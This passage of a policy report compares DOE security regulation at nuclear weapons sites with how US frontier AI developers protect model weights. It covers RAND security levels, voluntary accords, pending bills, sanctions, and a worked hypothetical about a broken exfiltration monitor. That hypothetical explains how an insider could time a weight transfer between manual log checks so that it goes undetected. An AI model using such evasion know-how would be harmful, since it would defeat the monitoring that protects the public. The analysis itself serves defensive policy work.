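The weapons sites keep a common threat policy, but it may be looser. The new order describes the DBT as a starting point for analysing threats, which is weaker than a list of attackers that a site must defeat, though the DBT order itself may still be stricter. The change is larger outside NNSA. General Alston argued after the break-in that Category I material needed the same protection everywhere in DOE, and the new order moves in the opposite direction. It could also bring back the "funding basis threat" at individual sites, because the organisation that pays for the guards will help decide how many attackers they must defeat.

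The order's rules on physical protection set no deadline for repairing a camera and no limit on false alarms. A site's plan can include both, and a good plan may suit the site better than a general rule. But if the plan omits them, a federal inspector has no departmental standard to cite. Contractors must also use a risk-based approach to decide on guard posts and patrols. NNSA's cost review of 2009 to 2012 had a similar aim, and staff at several sites thought it undervalued patrols.

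DOE did avoid one of the mistakes in NNSA's 2010 Policy Letters, which had let contractors accept some risks themselves. Under the new order, only federal officials may accept security risk, and they may not delegate that responsibility. An approved site plan also has the force of a DOE order, so a contractor that violates it can face civil penalties. EHSS still reviews the plans for consistency with the requirements but does not approve them.

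The order takes effect at each site when DOE changes that site's contract. Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois that does no weapons work, had the new order in its contract by 18 August, according to its *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*. The weapons sites may take longer.

### The pressure for lighter rules returns

Order 470.7 belongs to a wider effort, formerly called Project Velocity. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that the effort's first phase revised or cancelled about 58 directives. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) says the department will maintain rigorous safety and security standards while giving scientists more time for their work. It cites more than three decades of recommendations from GAO, the National Academies and others. Those bodies criticised needless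 complexity, but GAO also repeatedly asked for better federal oversight of security.

DOE had already gone further with experimental commercial reactors, which it oversees under a separate programme. In August 2025, the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025) gave local officials wide authority to decide how to achieve security. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that DOE had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, from its orders for these reactors. DOE shared the new orders with the companies it was regulating before publishing them. The cuts included hundreds of pages on training guards and securing nuclear material, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

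DOE told NPR that removing unnecessary rules would help innovation without jeopardising safety. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026) that the new standards were vague and hard to enforce, and left too much to the companies. A page count is a poor measure of security, since many of the deleted pages could have been redundant. These orders do not apply to the weapons sites, so they are evidence of DOE's general direction but not of conditions at Y-12.

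The trend has exceptions. In February 2026, DOE issued an intelligence order that added mandatory counterintelligence requirements to federal contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026).

Even so, DOE is again complaining about prescriptive rules, cancelling directives in bulk and moving decisions to the sites, as it did in 2010. The evidence that this has given contractors more discretion is more mixed. They have more freedom to propose their own measures, but federal officials must approve the plans and accept the risk. DOE approved the order only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether security at the weapons sites has become better or worse.

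NNSA is making its security depend more on the judgement of those federal officials, so much will depend on whether they have the time and knowledge to challenge a contractor's plan. But NNSA's federal workforce fell by nearly 12 percent, from 1,991 in the first quarter of fiscal year 2025 to 1,755 in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to an October 2026 GAO report covered in Defense Daily's *GAO*. The figures cover the whole agency, so they do not show how many security specialists left.

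## What a government baseline for AI developers could take from this record

At a weapons site, a federal official has to approve the security plan and accept whatever risk remains. No government official has that role at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. As of early December 2026, the federal measures aimed specifically at these companies' security appear to be either voluntary or still bills in Congress.

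AI developers' closest equivalent to highly enriched uranium is their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, the RAND researcher explained that a thief can run the copy outside the developer's monitoring and train away its built-in safeguards. He thought almost nothing could then stop the thief from misusing it.

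### How developers describe their attackers

Nevo was also lead author on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, written with Karpur and other colleagues. The report sorts attackers by ability, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations, and defines five security levels. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in a summary of the same title that the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could manage each.

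A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop criminal syndicates and insiders, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with secret tampering, describes level 4 as stopping the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, including many foreign intelligence agencies, and level 5 as stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

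Like a design basis threat, each of RAND's levels is based on a particular enemy and the defences needed to defeat it. But DOE's policy requires a site to have those defences, while RAND's levels only describe them, so someone still has to decide which level a developer must reach.

The levels have nevertheless become a common vocabulary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for reaching level 5 in AI data centres. It assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar scale to research ideas, which are harder to protect because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

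Frontier developers' defences are probably well below level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, puts them at roughly level 3, which would not stop a capable state. This is one writer's estimate, and companies have good reason not to publish the details needed to check it.

Developers also set their own targets. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published safety policies. The policies it compared use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had committed to strengthening their safeguards as their models improved. But the commitments were not legally binding, and companies used different thresholds, controls and technical standards.

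European and California rules put some outside pressure on AI developers. Companies can follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for them to specify which attackers their security should stop. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Both let the company decide which attackers to defend against, much as if B&W Y-12 had written its own threat policy.

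### Washington's voluntary approach

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord was voluntary. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, assessments by an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board.

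The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four promises. They mainly concern models that misbehave, for example by hacking into other systems, and none mentions model theft. A company could therefore keep all four and still have model weights that a foreign agency can copy. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the promises into law as the technology develops.

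Federal testing also concentrates on the models. Every major US developer lets the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, examine models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for such access and ruled out using it as a licensing system. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill from November that would make reviews mandatory and assign them to the National Security Agency (NSA). But the NSA would look for dangerous capabilities in the model, not for weaknesses in the developer's security.

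Other bills come closer to addressing the security of model weights, but would produce only advice. One would have the NSA write a security playbook for developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*. Another would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards against distillation, in which outsiders extract a model's abilities by using it, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

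This could change quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats had won both houses of Congress and that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting her AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, with added audit requirements. A federal task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Developers planning security for 2028 cannot tell whether the rules will be stricter or looser by then.

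### How weights differ from uranium

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) borrows from nuclear regulators and treaties. Mitch and colleagues studied commercial nuclear plants and contractors that handle classified information, but no DOE weapons site. The lessons for AI developers drawn here from the record of sites like Y-12 are therefore this report's own inferences, and several differences limit how far they apply.

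An inventory can reveal that uranium has been stolen, but not that model weights have been copied, because copying leaves the original in place. DOE's strategy of containment with recapture also has no equivalent for weights, because nobody can retrieve every copy of a file once it has left the developer's network. A developer therefore has to prevent the copying or stop the copy from leaving.

Attackers can also work from abroad and try many times without facing an armed guard. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* mentions a physical attack only as a last resort. Model weights can fill terabytes, but copying them is trivial for someone with "unthrottled access".

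A developer could delay the theft of a model's weights by limiting the speed of its outbound connection. In an invented example where the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could send them out in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need about 18 hours at 250 megabits a second. Like a wall at Y-12, the limit helps only if somebody notices the theft in the meantime, and it does nothing against an insider who carries the data out on a drive.

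Insiders are a bigger problem for AI developers than for DOE because many of the developers' employees have no security clearance. Outside firms add to the risk. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows why a baseline has to cover suppliers, as DOE's contracts already do.

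One DOE remedy, guarding fewer places, seems to transfer well. *Security* said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, but expected them to confine the weights to data centres. Removing a copy from a laptop takes minutes, compared with the roughly five years it took to clear Livermore of plutonium and uranium.

### Who names the attacker

The table compares the two systems on the five questions that caused most of the trouble at DOE.

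| Question | DOE weapons sites | US frontier developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who names the attacker? | DOE, in a secret policy | Each developer, in its own policy |
| Who pays? | The government | The developer |
| Who may accept risk? | A designated federal official | The developer's managers and board |
| Who tests? | The contractor, federal staff and independent federal inspectors | The developer and its auditors; CAISI tests models |
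| What are the main sanctions? | Lower fees, fines and loss of the contract | Loss of customers and reputation, and penalties under state or EU law |

A government is better placed than a company to specify which attacker developers should plan for, because it knows more about foreign intelligence agencies. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* proposes that agencies share intelligence with developers, possibly through an industry association. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts for *AI Security Priorities*, and concluded that developers face state threats no company can handle alone.

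The government would still have to specify which state attackers developers must defend against. Mitch and colleagues sketch a federal regime that would require developers of the riskiest models to defend against "nation-state threats", but the standards they have in mind correspond to RAND's levels 3 and 4, which leave out the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Leaving those out may be sensible, since level 5 is very hard to reach, but the government should state the exclusion explicitly. Otherwise, a company and a regulator could both say "state attackers" and mean quite different ones.

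To avoid a "funding basis threat" like DOE's in 2003, the regulator should establish the threat before it looks at the cost, as GAO's James Noel advised DOE. It should then record any shortfall as accepted risk.

The legal route would also have to be different, since no government contract covers a developer's whole business. Congress could pass a law, or agencies could buy AI only from developers that meet the standard, though Mitch and colleagues point out that a purchasing rule would miss companies that do not sell to the government. DOE's weapons laboratories could perhaps add security terms to their agreements with AI companies. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* discusses the risks of such agreements.

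### Who pays

DOE pays for the guards at Y-12, so cutting patrols saves public money. An AI developer pays for its own security while competing with companies that may spend less on theirs. If someone steals its model, the developer loses revenue, but the public bears most of the harm if the thief uses the model in an attack.

In a hypothetical example, a defence costs $500 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion. The defence is then worth $1.2 billion a year to society but only $200 million to the company, so the company has no commercial reason to buy it.

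The government could either order the company to buy the defence or itself pay at least $300 million of the cost. Gekker and colleagues favour public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

Whether the public or the company pays, there will be pressure to plan for a weaker enemy, either from the budget office, as happened at DOE, or from the company's lobbyists. Public money would probably work best for shared tools, such as the tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights that Gekker and colleagues list among their priorities, since every developer could use them and no single company's security level would depend on that year's grant.

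### Who may accept the risk

Unlike a weapons contractor, a developer can accept almost any risk to its own model weights, within the limits set by its board and by state or EU law. The White House accord at least involves the board. But directors answer to shareholders, and most of the people a stolen model could harm are neither shareholders nor customers.

A federal official's approval matters most when a developer wants to fall short of the required security level, extend a deadline or keep a temporary substitute in place. The official should not have to approve every decision about a company's network. Each exception needs an expiry date even if the government approves it, because at Y-12 NNSA itself ordered the pause in compliance.

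### Who tests

The accord's outside auditor would improve on self-assessment. But the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies plan to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves.

A draft bill from June 2026 would go further and require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. They would check whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could still pass.

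Other industries have had trouble with outside checks too. Mitch and colleagues cite a study of the scanning tools that companies use to show they protect payment card data. Some tools missed known weaknesses, and companies received certificates anyway. Y-12's high ratings rested instead on the contractor's own reports, but in both cases nobody tried hard enough to break in.

The better test is a mock attack by people the developer neither chooses nor warns. Mitch and colleagues suggest using NSA or federal cyber-security teams, which already test defence contractors for free. Private testers could help too. Gekker and colleagues rank specifications for top-level mock attacks among the most cost-effective priorities. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose this conflict of interest. The government would also need enough skilled staff of its own to judge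 the results. According to HSS, many DOE sites lacked such staff in 2012.

### Which sanctions are credible

NNSA could eventually hire another company to run Y-12, but the government cannot replace an AI developer this way, because the developer owns its models and employs the people who understand them. Replacing the developer's management would require something close to nationalisation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might let a president move frontier training into a government project, but notes that experts disagree about how far the Act's powers reach.

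Fines are simpler, but they have to be large. The June draft bill would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. In the earlier example, a company that skips the $500 million defence already faces an expected loss of $200 million from theft. If inspectors are certain to find the violation on the first day, the fine raises the expected total to $565 million, and the company will comply. If they have only a 50 percent chance of finding it, the total is about $383 million, and ignoring the rule is cheaper. Better testing would therefore make the same fine more effective.

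Mitch and colleagues would also let a regulator suspend the training or release of new models. That threat would worry a company racing its rivals, but a long suspension could set back national goals or agencies that depend on the company's models. A regulator might hesitate for the same reason NNSA could not close Y-12 for a year. Stopping new training also does not protect weights the company already stores.

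Smaller powers would be easier to use. A regulator could order a developer to disconnect one set of weights, slow an outgoing connection or withdraw a supplier's access until the company fixes a fault. The Commerce Department has already used export controls to limit access to two Anthropic models because of their cyber capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

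### A missed deadline and a broken monitor

In a hypothetical case, a law requires a developer to reach level 4 by 1 January 2028, so that it can withstand the standard operations of a leading foreign intelligence agency. In March 2027, the regulator circulates a draft that would lower the requirement to level 3. The developer expects the draft to pass and stops its upgrades. In April, its tool for monitoring traffic out of the model weight store breaks, and an analyst starts checking the logs by hand every morning.

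The company could truthfully write in its quarterly report that it is awaiting a revised rule and has a substitute in place for the broken tool. Both statements would sound reasonable, but the regulator would not learn from them how much protection is left.

As in the earlier example, a thief needs about 18 hours to send out the weights. The tool had a 90 percent chance of detecting the transfer within minutes. The analyst has a 50 percent chance of spotting it at the morning check, but only if the transfer is still running then. A transfer that starts at a random time has a 75 percent chance of overlapping the check, so the chance of detecting it in time is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38 percent. An insider who knows the routine can start just after one check and finish before the next, which lowers the chance of detection to zero.

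| Problem | What the company reports | What would expose the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades have stopped | Awaiting a revised rule | A record of who approved the pause and when the approval expires |
| The tool is broken | Substitute in place | A dated repair log with a time limit |
| The manual check is weak | Check completed every day | An unannounced attempt to send out a dummy file as large as the weights |
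| The tool stays broken | Repair in progress | An official's power to slow the connection or disconnect the weights |

The dummy file is the most informative of these because it tests the tool, the analyst and the response together. It would also reveal unrecorded faults, such as a monitor that runs but no longer sends alerts. The repair log is cheaper and covers every day, but it depends on the company to record faults honestly.

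The power to slow the connection would help immediately. At a quarter of the normal speed, the transfer would take about 71 hours and span at least two morning checks, even if the thief knew the routine. If the analyst's mistakes are independent from one morning to the next, the chance of detection would rise to at least 75 percent. The slower connection would also inconvenience the company's own staff, which would give managers a reason to repair the tool.

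Some current proposals would catch part of the problem. Mitch and colleagues want developers to report every quarter how long they take to detect an incident, and in this case the figure should rise from minutes to as much as a day. That works only if the company measures the time with tests rather than estimating it. The White House accord covers whether monitoring works as intended, so an auditor might find the broken tool, although the accord's wording is mainly about monitoring the models. A rule on reporting theft would not help, because here the developer probably would not discover the theft. The bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* would give developers seven days to report stolen weights, starting from the day they discover the theft.

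### The case against a state baseline

Cost is the most common objection. Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards as the most secure of their four options but also the most burdensome for industry. Small companies in particular struggle with the security rules for defence contractors, and some stay out of defence work. Strict rules could also slow American developers but not their foreign competitors.

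The burden would be smaller if the strictest rules applied only to a few companies. Mitch and colleagues would decide which rules apply based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This would spare most start-ups, though a small company could still hold a dangerous model. The argument about foreign competition also partly supports a baseline, because a competitor that steals a model's weights benefits from the research without paying for it. Nobody can yet show how much the spending would improve security. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which existing regimes protect companies best.

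Secrecy is harder to deal with. Outsiders already cannot check DOE's classified policy, and a secret policy would work even less well at a company where many of the engineers who have to carry it out would not be allowed to read it. A regulator would also collect security plans describing every developer's weak points, which would make it a target for spies.

Much of the policy could be public, however. RAND has already published its security levels, and disclosing that developers must reach level 4 would reveal little to a foreign agency about how any of them do it. The government could publish the required level, the deadline and the number of exceptions, and keep the intelligence and test results secret. Inspectors could read the most sensitive plans at the company without taking copies.

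Critics can also point out that governments update their rules slowly. Mitch and colleagues cite federal cyber-security guidance for chemical plants that the responsible department had not revised for more than a decade. AI developers change their systems much faster, so security rules that name particular tools could soon force companies to spend money on obsolete ones.

DOE's record only partly supports this objection, because DOE was slow to revise its threat policy after 2001 but then changed it faster than the sites could keep up. A baseline could avoid both problems by keeping the class of attacker fixed for several years and updating the technical guidance more often. The regulator would still need to repeat its tests. Nevo expects AI to make attackers with less funding more capable, so defences that meet a given level today may not meet it in two years.

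Voluntary standards, which *AI Integrity* recommends, would avoid most of these drawbacks and could start sooner. They would help companies that want better security but do not know how to achieve it. They would do much less for a company that knows what to do but finds it too expensive, and they would not require it to tell anyone when it stops trying.
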